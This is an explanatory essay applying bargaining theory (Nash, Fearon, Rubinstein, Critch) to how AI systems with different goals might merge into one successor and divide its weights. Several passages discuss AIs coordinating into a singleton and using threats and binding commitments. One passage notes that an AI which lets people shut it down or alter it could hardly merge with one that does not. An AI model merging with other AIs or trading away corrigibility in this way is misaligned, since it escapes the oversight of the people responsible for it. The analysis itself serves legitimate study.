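# Fairness conventions, focal points and bargaining power in dividing the goals of a merged AI

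## What is divided when AI systems merge, and what could set the shares?

In writing about advanced AI, a merger is when two or more AI systems with different goals replace themselves with one system that pursues a combination of those goals. Proponents present it as an alternative to fighting, trading or splitting up territory. The parties have to settle how much each set of goals will count in the successor, and therefore how much of the available matter and energy each set will receive. What would set those terms is partly a question for bargaining theory, the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how parties divide a gain they can only make together, and partly a question about what kind of bargainers AI systems will turn out to be.

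### The merger proposal

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) gave an early statement of the idea in *trade or merge?*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about future technology. Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when the people who run it pursue their own goals.

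Dai thought that AIs could escape the second kind of cost. Two of them would build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes), then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai judged much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

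Each AI has an incentive to cheat by keeping its assets after the other has transferred its own. Later discussion of the scheme produced a safeguard. The builders program the successor to carry out the joint plan only if both AIs transfer their assets. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he argued that the ability to merge would be a competitive advantage. AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Merging would also put some safety designs at a disadvantage, because an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not.

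In both of Dai's posts the parties "agree" on the weights, but Dai gives no rule for setting them. The blogger Scott Alexander gave one in an April 2018 essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) also issued as a recording. He imagined a human-built AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meeting an alien-built one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. War could destroy either of them, would use up resources on armaments and might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party. It would also be rather pointless if both could predict the odds. They could each take half the universe, but Alexander thought they would prefer a "values handshake", in which both rewrite themselves as a child system that shares their values in proportion to their strength. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning a war, the child would make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The child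 could put each resource to whichever use suited it best, without any need for trade, and would meet outsiders as one party. Alexander wrote this as an April Fools' Day speculation on theology, and he did not derive the 60-40 rule.

### The bargain in numbers

In a simple example, one system makes paperclips, another makes staples, and they have 100 units of metal between them. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and an agent that follows it chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average number. Each system's utility function counts the units of metal made into its own product.

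If the two do not agree, they fight. The war destroys half of the 100 units of metal, and the winner takes the rest. The paperclip system wins with 80% probability, so on average it can expect 40 units from a war and the staple system 10. These are their disagreement payoffs, what each can expect without a deal. A deal would save the 50 units that war would destroy, which are the surplus. The divisions that use all 100 units make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither party can gain without the other losing. Both systems do better than war under any division on the frontier that gives the paperclip system more than 40 units and less than 90, and they bargain over which of these divisions to choose.

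The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other available outcome should be better for both parties. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain equally, which Nash read as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. Striking out bargains that the parties would not have chosen anyway should change nothing, and neither should measuring a party's utility on a different scale. He proved that only one rule meets all these conditions: choose the outcome that maximises

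(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. If the paperclip system gets x units, the product is (x − 40) × (90 − x), which is greatest at x = 65. The staple system gets 35, and each has gained 25. Whenever utility rises in step with the thing divided, as it does here, the solution takes this form: each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, a rule known as split-the-difference. In Nash's own version, with money on the table, both bargainers make the same money profit.

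Set beside Alexander's rule and a plain equal split, the Nash solution falls in the middle.

| Rule | Paperclip system | Staple system | Gains over war | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the odds of victory | 80 | 20 | 40 and 10 | 400 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 65 | 35 | 25 and 25 | 625 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 10 and 40 | 400 |

All three divisions are on the Pareto frontier, and both systems prefer any of them to war. Two of the three take account of power but still differ by 15 units, so knowing that the shares depend on strength is not enough to determine how large they are.

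Nash confined his 1950 paper to cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent, which excludes two armies. His formula still gives an answer once the war payoffs are fixed, but parties who can fight can also try to change those payoffs beforehand. Suppose the staple system finds a way to spoil metal during a war, so that the paperclip system could expect only 20 units from fighting instead of 40, while the staple system could still expect 10. The Nash division moves from 65-35 to 55-45. The staple system gets a larger share because it has gained threat capacity, the ability to make the other side worse off if there is no deal, even though it is no better at getting metal for itself.

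An outside option, by contrast, is an alternative that a party can leave the negotiation to take, which ends the bargaining. If a third system offered the staple system 20 units to join it instead, the staple system would have an outside option worth 20 and would turn down any deal that gave it less.

So far the example has used shares, meaning the part of the resources that goes to each party's goals. Dai's proposal instead uses merger weights, w₁ and w₂, which multiply the two utility functions in the sum that the merged system maximises, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. A party's weight can differ from its share. If the paperclip function has a weight of 0.6 and the staple function 0.4, each unit of metal adds 0.6 to the total as paperclips but only 0.4 as staples, so the merged system makes only paperclips. A 60-40 weighting produces a 60-40 mix only for some utility functions, such as those that grow with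 the logarithm of each system's metal, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) considers two AIs. One scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same target for staples, so they cannot both succeed. A successor that maximised the unweighted sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance. The AI with the worse chance would expect this and refuse to merge. It would agree only to something like a coin toss between the two goals. But an agent that follows standard decision theory never ranks a toss between two outcomes above the better of the two, so the successor would have to be irrational by the standard definition.

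Differences of belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's second case, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and each guess at the combination uses up something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Separately, each would try its guess, because the expected value of 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, and would try neither, so both AIs would decline the merger. Two systems may therefore have to agree on a division of resources or a lottery, since a pair of weights will not always express a deal that both would accept.

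### Focal points and fairness conventions

None of this explains why people so often settle on half. The economist Thomas Schelling's explanation starts from coordination. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to suppose that they had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place arranged and no way to communicate. Any place would do if both went there. More than half of his respondents, most of whom were probably from around New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A focal point, which many writers call a Schelling point, is an outcome like these that parties converge on because each expects the other to find it salient.

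The station's salience depends on who is asked. Interviewed decades later in Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling said that many of the people he had asked were students. He said that most New England colleges at the time took only men or only women, and couples needed somewhere to meet for dates. Respondents without that history would have had less reason to think of the station.

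Schelling found that focal points also work when interests conflict. He asked pairs to divide $100 by writing down claims without communicating. Each person got what he claimed if the two claims totaled $100 or less, and otherwise neither got anything. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Schelling thought the even split was arbitrary and attributed it to "recognizable mathematical purity" rather than a sense of justice. He also showed that people easily abandon it. In another problem with the same logic, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax bill without communicating. Most respondents split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an even split.

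The tax problem matters for mergers because it shows that a focal point need not be an equal split. If two systems are told that their odds in a war are 80-20, those odds may become the focal point for dividing the merged AI's goals, as incomes did for dividing the tax. The experiments were informal and used small samples, and merging systems could presumably talk, unlike Schelling's subjects. But Schelling argued that the same principles often help explain bargaining with full communication.

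A fairness convention is broader than a single focal point. It is a shared rule for dividing gains, such as an equal split, that parties expect one another to follow across cases. It is hard to say what an equal split would mean for two systems with different goals, because a utility function has no natural unit.

### The two answers

Conventions might constrain the terms of a merger. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a forum post about preventing conflicts between AIs that could cause extreme suffering, suggests that it is early enough for people to "seed public training data" with bargaining solutions and with Schelling points for AIs to coordinate on. A commenter defending the idea argued that powerful AIs will probably be descendants of today's language models and may apply whatever bargaining rules their training instilled without reflecting on them. People could therefore make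 one solution the focal point by training enough systems to use it, which the commenter guessed might mean more than a third, but they would have to do so before the leading developers settle the training data. The AIs would not need to care about fairness as long as each expected the others to hold to the rule, much as Schelling's subjects expected a claim of $50.

The rival answer is that strategic systems would settle only on terms that reflect what each could get or do without a deal. Alexander's handshake is the plainest version, because strength alone sets his 60-40 mix. In the same forum discussion, an opponent of the seeding plan argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have every incentive to be good at bargaining and would not need humans to supply the mathematics. If that is right, an equal split in the training data is only a fact about people,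 and a system that can do better by refusing it will refuse. But later in his essay, Alexander allowed that the strong members of a pact might give weaker members more than their strength would get them, because each strong member would have wanted such a rule if it had been weak.

### Could AI systems merge at all?

No AI systems have merged in this sense, and the main doubt about whether they could is that they may have no explicit goals to merge. Today's leading systems are neural networks, large collections of numbers that training adjusts, and no line of code in them states a goal. A 2023 forum question, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, argues that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying they could merge them is not much better than saying humans could. It adds that reading one another's source code would help AIs coordinate about as much as looking at each other's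 brain scans would help people.

Dai had already answered this objection in the discussion of his 2019 post. He said AIs would not need to write down their utility functions, because they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions and optimise a weighted average of the outputs. If those parts were too entangled with the rest to separate in some AIs, then nearly as intelligent AIs with cleanly separable parts could merge and should outcompete them. He also argued more generally that designers, or evolution among AIs, will search a far wider range of minds than biology did and will favour minds that coordinate well. Another participant doubted that selection would favour such minds, because it also rewards those who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual.

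In his reply, Dai predicts which designs will win, but nobody has yet carried out the separation his prediction relies on. He granted that a successor might run on the outputs of two networks it did not understand, but said the parties would probably have to look inside the networks to determine how to weight those outputs. Systems that could not look inside might still build a successor together, but they would have to settle its terms without knowing exactly what the other side wanted or how strongly.

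## Why might strategic systems divide by power alone, and what does power leave open?

The argument for dividing by power alone relies on forecasts of a fight rather than on fairness. Two AI systems that could fight each other can both estimate how the fight would go. Neither has a reason to accept a deal worth less to it than what it expects from fighting, so any deal they reach must give each side at least that much. If the forecast shifts towards one side, that side can insist on more.

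A participant in an online forum discussion of war between superintelligences considered a merger between a benevolent AI and one that wants only paperclips. The participant expected them to merge at once, without a war or the arms race before it. The losses each side expected from a war would still affect their bargaining over how much weight the merged AI gave to each side's goals. For example, if the paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of what the other side valued, the merged AI would give paperclips more weight, even if nobody ever pressed the button.

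### One conflict, several acceptable deals

Suppose two systems, A and B, want to divide 100 units of resources, and each counts only the units that go to its own goals. A conflict would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80. A would win with probability 0.6, so A can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. These are their disagreement payoffs. Neither system will accept less than its disagreement payoff, so any agreement must give A at least 48 units and at most 100 − 32 = 68.

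The forecast rules out any division that gives A less than 48 or more than 68 units, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining divisions the parties will reach. If they divide by the odds of victory, they get 60-40. If they share the gain from not fighting equally, each gets 10 units more than it expects from fighting, and the division is 58-42. An equal split gives A 50 units, still two more than it expects from fighting. So two systems that cared only about what they could get by force could both accept 50-50 if something led them to it.

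A modest change in the odds would lead A to reject an equal split. If A would win with probability 0.7, the disagreement payoffs are 56 and 24, and A does better by fighting than by taking half. Someone who favors equal splits might then fall back on the deal-me-out rule, which divides the whole equally unless one party could get more than half elsewhere. In that case, that party receives exactly what it could get elsewhere.

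| | A wins with probability 0.6 | A wins with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoffs | 48 and 32 | 56 and 24 |
| Range for A's share | 48 to 68 | 56 to 76 |
| Division by victory odds | 60-40 | 70-30 |
| Split-the-difference | 58-42 | 66-34 |
| Deal-me-out | 50-50 | 56-44 |
| Equal split | Both accept | A refuses |

At odds of 0.7 all three surviving rules favour A, as the power argument predicts. They still differ by up to 14 units.

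### Fearon's bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon gave this reasoning its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational states ever fight when both know that war will leave them less to share. In his model, possible settlements lie on a line from 0 to 1. State A prefers settlements closer to 1, and state B prefers those closer to 0. A wins a war with probability p, and fighting reduces their payoffs by c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A therefore expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from war, and B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer any settlement between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

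In the example, p corresponds to 60 units. A loses 12 units by fighting and B loses 8, so the range runs from 60 − 12 = 48 to 60 + 8 = 68. Its position depends on how the losses are divided as well as on the odds of victory. If the same total loss fell mostly on B, with 4 units for A and 16 for B, the range would run from 56 to 76. A would then refuse an equal split even though its odds were still only 60-40.

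Writers on AI sometimes draw conclusions that don't follow from this model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a 2025 forum post that builds on Fearon, describes the peaceful alternative as a split roughly in proportion to military strength. Such a split is always inside the bargaining range, but so are many others.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the thing in dispute can be divided. He thought truly indivisible issues were rare, because states can make side payments or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

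Attitudes to risk matter more for AI systems, because their goals could take almost any shape. Suppose that each system's utility is the square root of its share, so that it prefers a sure 50 units to an even chance of 100 or nothing. A would now take any sure share above 28.8 units rather than fight, and B any share above 12.8. The range of shares for A that both systems prefer to fighting grows to 58.4 units, although a conflict would still destroy only 20.

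Goals with a threshold have the opposite effect. Suppose that A and B each need 60 units and care about nothing else, like Dai's two AIs that each needed 60% of the universe. The winner of a war would have 80, so the destruction wouldn't matter to it. If they drew lots instead, each would insist on at least its chance of winning the war, 60% for A and 40% for B, so only one lottery would be acceptable to both. For systems like these, power alone settles the terms, and there is nothing left for a fairness convention to settle.

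### How much room a convention has

Suppose A and B value each unit equally. Let T be the total, L the amount that conflict would destroy and p the probability that A wins. To avoid conflict, A must get at least p(T − L) and B at least (1 − p)(T − L). These minimum shares add up to T − L, so the parties can divide the remaining L units in any way without driving either one to fight. The range of peaceful divisions is therefore exactly as wide as the loss that conflict would cause. Changing p shifts the range but does not change its width.

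With A's odds held at 0.6, the cost of conflict alone decides how much is left open.

| Units that conflict destroys | Range for A's share | Victory odds | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8 to 60.8 | 60 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| 20 | 48 to 68 | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| 90 | 6 to 96 | 60 | 51 | 50 |

When conflict would destroy little, every rule that both sides would accept gives nearly the same division, so the power view is right for practical purposes. A would reject an equal split once its odds of winning rose above about 0.51. Power rules out only the extreme divisions when conflict would destroy much of the total. If a war would destroy at least half the total, neither side could expect more than half from fighting, so both would accept an equal split at any odds.

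The table also shows that split-the-difference depends less on power as war gets more destructive. The rule averages the victory-odds split and the equal split, giving the equal split a weight of L/T. At a loss of 20 units, that is 80% of 60 plus 20% of 50, or 58. Dividing by the odds gives 60 however destructive the war is. Ignoring destruction may be odd for a rule that people put forward as the obvious reading of power, because a system with poor odds but the means to ruin everything would gain nothing from its threat.

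The forum participant who proposed the merger seems to have used both rules without distinguishing them. In one comment, about a paperclip AI that the other side could certainly defeat, the participant suggested that if war would destroy X resources, it is better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. In another, the two AIs would share the larger total "according to the war's predicted outcome". Suppose A is sure to win and war would destroy 20 units. Splitting the avoided loss equally gives B 10 units, while dividing by the predicted outcome gives B nothing. If B has the button, so that war would leave A with 50 units instead of 80, B's share rises to 25 under the first rule and stays at zero under the second. The claim that the button gives paperclips more weight therefore depends on a particular convention for dividing the surplus. Another participant worried that the scheme would reward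 the paperclip AI for arming itself, since systems that foresee the bargain can choose their threats with it in mind.

Some theorists have tried to narrow the range to a single settlement using power alone. The economist József Sákovics and a co-author start from how the parties would resolve a direct conflict over any given set of outcomes, and reach a unique settlement. It can be seen as the end of a series of partial agreements, each reflecting the parties' relative power. In the example, A and B might first secure their 48 and 32 units, then consider what would happen if they fought over the remaining 20. Suppose that A would again win with probability 0.6 and that a fifth of the stake would again be lost. A could expect another 9.6 units and B another 6.4, which leaves 4 to divide. Repeating this step indefinitely brings them to a 60-40 split.

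This is the best defence of dividing by the odds, but it works only if a fight over the leftovers would have the same odds as the original war and destroy the same share of what was at stake. If any fight would destroy 20 units whatever the stake, neither side could gain by fighting over the last 20, and the series would stop after its first step. The parties would also have to keep each partial agreement binding while they argued about the rest.

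### Offers, counter-offers and the outside option

The order of moves can also determine who gets the surplus. In one of Fearon's simpler models, A changes the division unilaterally and B can only accept or fight. If A knows B's payoffs, it takes 68 units and leaves B with the 32 that B could get by force. If B moves first instead, A ends up with 48. The whole surplus of 20 units goes to whichever side can impose a division first.

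Most bargainers can respond to an offer with a counter-offer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed that case in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model and its extensions. Two players take turns offering ways to divide a prize. The player who receives an offer can accept it, which ends the game, or refuse it and make a counter-offer one period later. They can go on for ever, but a prize received one period later is worth only a fraction δ of what it is worth now.

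A player in this game can announce that an offer is final, but the other can ignore the announcement unless the first player would benefit from carrying it out. If players ignore empty threats, the game has one solution, in which each player offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing. Suppose the player making the offer keeps a fraction x of the prize. By refusing, the other could make the next offer and keep x one period later, which is worth δx today. So 1 − x = δx, and x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first player keeps 52.6% and the second gets 47.4%. If δ is 0.99, the split is 50.3 to 49.7, and as the time between offers shrinks, each player's share approaches one half.

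Strategic bargaining can produce an equal split when the players are equally patient, even if neither cares about fairness. If A lost 1% of the value for each day of delay and B lost 2%, and offers followed each other quickly, A would get two-thirds. If each player instead lost a fixed amount per period of delay, the player who lost less would get everything when it made the first offer.

Conflict is an outside option in this model. Suppose A and B are equally patient, get nothing while they talk and can start a war after refusing an offer. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning, it expects about 50 units from continuing to talk and 48 from war. B knows that A would rather keep bargaining, so a threat to fight gives B no reason to improve its offer. They split 50-50, as they would if war were impossible. If A's chance of winning is 0.7, war is worth 56 to A, so the threat is credible. B then has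 to offer 56, but no more, because that is enough to keep A from choosing war.

This is the outside option principle, and it yields deal-me-out. An outside option affects the deal only if a party would take it, in which case it sets a floor under that party's share. Economists had often entered such options into the Nash formula as disagreement payoffs, which would give splits of 58-42 and 66-34. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called that practice naive, and their laboratory results favoured deal-me-out.

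Whether a war counts as an outside option or as a disagreement payoff depends on how it would start. If it starts only when A or B chooses it, and they can otherwise keep talking, it is an outside option. But suppose that each refused offer carries a 10% chance of war breaking out without either side choosing it, perhaps because automated defences misread a signal. Every refusal now risks war, so the war payoffs act as disagreement payoffs and affect every offer. In the solution, A gets 58.5 units if A makes the first offer and 57.5 if B does. As the chance of an outbreak per round shrinks, both figures approach 58, the split-the-difference result.

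*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proves the general version of this. It considers both bargainers who settle because they are impatient and bargainers who settle because the talks may collapse. In both cases the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but only if the analyst picks the disagreement point that suits the case. Two pairs of systems with identical weapons and odds could therefore settle at 50-50 and 58-42 respectively, because war would be a choice for one pair and an accident for the other.

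The division may also depend on what the parties already hold. Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* describes two states that exchange offers about revising the status quo. If each state keeps what it has until they agree, what it can expect from an endless stalemate depends on its current holdings, and it might go to war instead. Predicting a merger from the balance of power would therefore require knowing what the systems possess while they negotiate, as well as which would win a conflict.

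These results depend on small details of the model. If a player can walk out right after the other refuses its offer, instead of after refusing an offer itself, the model has several solutions. In some of them, the other player believes a threat to leave that it would otherwise ignore. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and each loses less than 1% from a round of delay, any division can be a solution. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein thought that this last problem would seldom matter in practice.

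A larger doubt for AI is their assumption that players cannot bind themselves. They pointed out that if one player could commit to holding out for some share, the other could do no better than commit to the rest, and the prediction would again be indeterminate. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, argues that advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. In his model, each AI chooses a bargaining program beforehand, and the program can be conditional. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. The parties might be bargaining over the written specification for a successor they train together, which is close to a merger. If one has committed to demanding 50% and the other 70%, they reach no deal, and each does what it had said it would do in that case,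 which may be war. DiGiovanni does not assume that the parties' expectations about each other are correct, so a wide range does not guarantee that they will land inside it.

### When strength is hidden

So far both systems have known the odds. If they disagree about them, the range of deals that both prefer to war can disappear. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.6. If war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, A wants at least 60 units and B at least 48, which is more than the total. No deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. A more destructive war would leave room for more disagreement about the odds. If it would destroy over half the total, some deal would be better for both systems even if each was certain of winning.

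Fearon did not think that a difference of opinion was enough to explain war between rational parties. If each knows that the other has information it lacks, each should doubt its own estimate, and both would gain by sharing what they know. But each also wants a better deal, so it wants the other to think it strong. Each would announce whatever got it the best terms, true or not, so the other learns nothing from the announcement. An action that a weak party would not dare to take is more convincing, but in Fearon's examples such actions, like mobilising troops, often raise the risk of war.

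Revealing the truth can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, and only if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. Japan might have gotten a better offer by sharing its reasons for confidence, but doing so would have revealed the plan it was relying on.

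The forum participants disagreed about whether AIs could avoid a war caused by secret information. The defender of the merger proposed that B promise A a larger share if A's secret passes an agreed check, and build the promise into the successor where A can see it. Failing that, the two AIs could simulate the war, or fight it in 1% of the universe, and accept the result as binding. Critics replied that B might have to expose its own code, including its secrets, to make the promise visible, and that merely mentioning a secret advantage could weaken it. One suspected that if a lack of information was serious enough to cause a war, it might also stop the AIs from agreeing to the check. None of the participants had a formal model, and the defender conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which almost nothing is known.

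In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) expects information failures to be especially likely between AIs and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AIs might assess each other better than people can assess either. But as long as any of their strength stays hidden, the forecast behind the power argument depends on how strong each system appears, and a merger based on it would favor the system that was better at seeming dangerous.

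### When agreements do not hold

Two countries may go to war even if they agree on the odds, as Dai pointed out in the discussion of his 2019 post. Suppose both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war if it loses the roll, and B's chance of being taken over rises to 99%. Paying B to surrender would not help either, because A could seize the payment afterwards.

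The same thing happens at the odds in the main example. If A and B drew lots for all 100 units and A attacked whenever it lost, B would have only a 16% chance of both winning the draw and defeating the attack. It would expect 12.8 units, far below the 32 it could expect from fighting at the start, so it would never agree to the draw. The parties therefore could not use the draw to save the 20 units that conflict would destroy.

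A first-strike advantage narrows the range of peaceful divisions in a similar way. If attacking first added 0.1 to either side's chance of winning, A would expect 56 units from a surprise attack and B would expect 40. Only shares between 56 and 60 for A would keep both of them peaceful, so an equal split would no longer be safe. With an advantage of 0.15, A would need 60 and B would need 44, so no division would be safe. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough to cause wars by themselves, but thought they made other causes worse by shrinking the range. Powell (2006) traced several such failures to a single cause, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

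Rapid shifts in power seem likely among AI systems that are still improving. Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 0.4 now but will be 0.1 in a year, when it could expect only 8 units from war. A can promise B 35 units permanently, but next year A could reopen the talks and offer 8. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 32.

A merger handles this problem better than most treaties because once two systems have handed everything to a successor, neither is left to break the deal, whereas states keep their armies after signing. Fixing the shares today would protect B against worse odds next year, so B would want to merge early, and A would want to wait if it could do so safely. The handover would still be risky, and the safeguard Dai described against cheating would have to work.

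### Weights that shift after the merger

Two systems that expect different things from the future would not want fixed merger weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about the world, and each knows what the other believes. Critch looked for policies on the Pareto frontier. He proved that at every step such a policy chooses the action that maximises

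w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. E₁ is party 1's expected utility under its own beliefs. P₁ is the probability that party 1 assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's past actions. E₂ and P₂ are defined the same way for party 2. Each time the machine observes something, the party that thought it more likely gains weight.

Critch illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each get 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and nothing from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour. No robot with fixed weights can carry it out.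 If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always halves the cake, and outside those limits it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever it sees. Under Critch's rule, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after the robot sees red, so Alice gets the whole cake.

The effect on a merger could be large. Suppose A and B agree on starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then observe an event to which A had assigned a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. A's weight would rise to about 0.93. If their predictions had been reversed, it would have fallen to about 0.14. A system that forecast badly could lose most of its influence without breaking any agreement or losing any battle. Both sides would willingly accept these terms because each expects its own predictions to do better.

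Critch assumes that the parties still disagree after learning from each other's opinions, and he notes that this is unrealistic if one of them has simply seen something that the other has not. The method also cannot settle a disagreement about who would have won a war, because the merger prevents the war they would be betting on. To settle it, the parties would have to arrange some trial that the successor can observe.

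The theorem also does not determine the starting weights, so a machine that serves only party 1 satisfies it too. Critch lists as open problems that the theorem does not account for what each party could get without a deal, and that a party has some incentive to exaggerate this to get a higher starting weight.

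## What would an equal split between two sets of goals be?

Critch's theorem leaves the starting weights open. Equal weights, the seemingly neutral choice for two systems that want their goals to count alike, have a definite meaning only once the systems agree on how to scale their utility functions, because utility has no natural unit.

### The missing unit

Oesterheld (2017) encountered the problem of scale in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which asks how agents in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating. If a utility function u represents an agent's preferences, then 100u and 0.01u represent them just as well. Adding up the utilities without weights doesn't help, because the choice of units then determines the weights.

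Suppose A and B divide a resource. A receives a fraction x of it and B receives the rest. A's utility is √x, so each further unit is worth less to A than the one before. B's utility is 1 − x, so every unit is worth the same to B. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A merged system that gives the two functions equal weights maximises

√x + (1 − x)

Maximizing the sum of the two utilities means giving A more of the resource for as long as A's utility rises faster than B's falls. If A's share is x, a small increase in x raises A's utility at a rate of 1/(2√x) and lowers B's at a rate of 1. The rates are equal when √x = 1/2, so A gets 25% of the resource.

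Writing A's utility as 2√x instead leaves A's choices unchanged, but the rates then match only at x = 1, so the equal-weight successor gives A everything. With ½√x, A gets about 6%.

### Weights are not shares

Even on a fixed scale, a goal's weight isn't the same as its share. If both utilities are linear, the goal with the larger weight gets everything, as in the paperclip and staple example. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same weighted total.

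If both utilities are logarithmic, a further unit adds w/x through A's goal and (1 − w)/(1 − x) through B's. These are equal when x = w, so each goal's share equals its weight. If both are square-root utilities, the split falls in between, with x/(1 − x) equal to the square of w/(1 − w).

| Weight on A's goal | A's share, both linear | A's share, both square-root | A's share, both logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
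| 0.50 | Any division | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 94% | 80% |

Logarithms don't remove the problem of units. If A's function is twice the logarithm of its share, equal weights give A 67% instead of 50%.

Two systems with linear goals can't express a 60-40 division as a pair of weights. A participant in a forum discussion of merging AIs proposed that the parties instead bargain over a probability distribution over weights, draw one pair from it, and build the successor with that pair. For a 60-40 deal, they could put a 60% chance on weights that favour A and 40% on weights that favour B. With linear goals, each side expects as much from this lottery as from a 60-40 division. Because the draw happens before the successor exists, the successor maximises one fixed sum and avoids the irrational preference for a coin toss that worried Dai.

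A lottery between extremes is wasteful when one goal has diminishing returns. In the square-root example, an even chance of the whole resource gives A an expected utility of 0.5, while half the resource for certain gives it 0.71. B gets 0.5 either way. In such a case the parties can use a single pair of weights instead of a lottery.

### Four equal splits of one resource

If A's utility is √x and B's is 1 − x, four rules that each treat the two sides alike in some respect give four different divisions. Maximizing the equal-weight sum of utilities gives A 25%, as above.

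The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product √x × (1 − x). As x increases, √x grows at a proportional rate of 1/(2x) and 1 − x shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − x). The product is largest when these rates are equal, so 1 − x = 2x and A gets one third.

In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule: choose the efficient outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Here each side's greatest possible gain is 1, which it would reach with the whole resource, so the rule requires √x = 1 − x. This gives x ≈ 0.38, and each side gets about 62% of its greatest possible gain. An equal split of the resource sets x at one half.

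Some pair of weights would produce each of these divisions. The weighted sum w√x + (1 − w)(1 − x) peaks where w/(2√x) = 1 − w, which rearranges to

w = 2√x / (1 + 2√x)

| Rule | What it makes equal | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | The weights | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash | Percentage gain and loss from a small shift | 33% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
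| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Fraction of greatest possible gain | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Equal resources | The resource | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A's share of the resource doubles while its weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.59. So two systems could agree that the weights should be roughly equal and still disagree about who gets a quarter of the resource.

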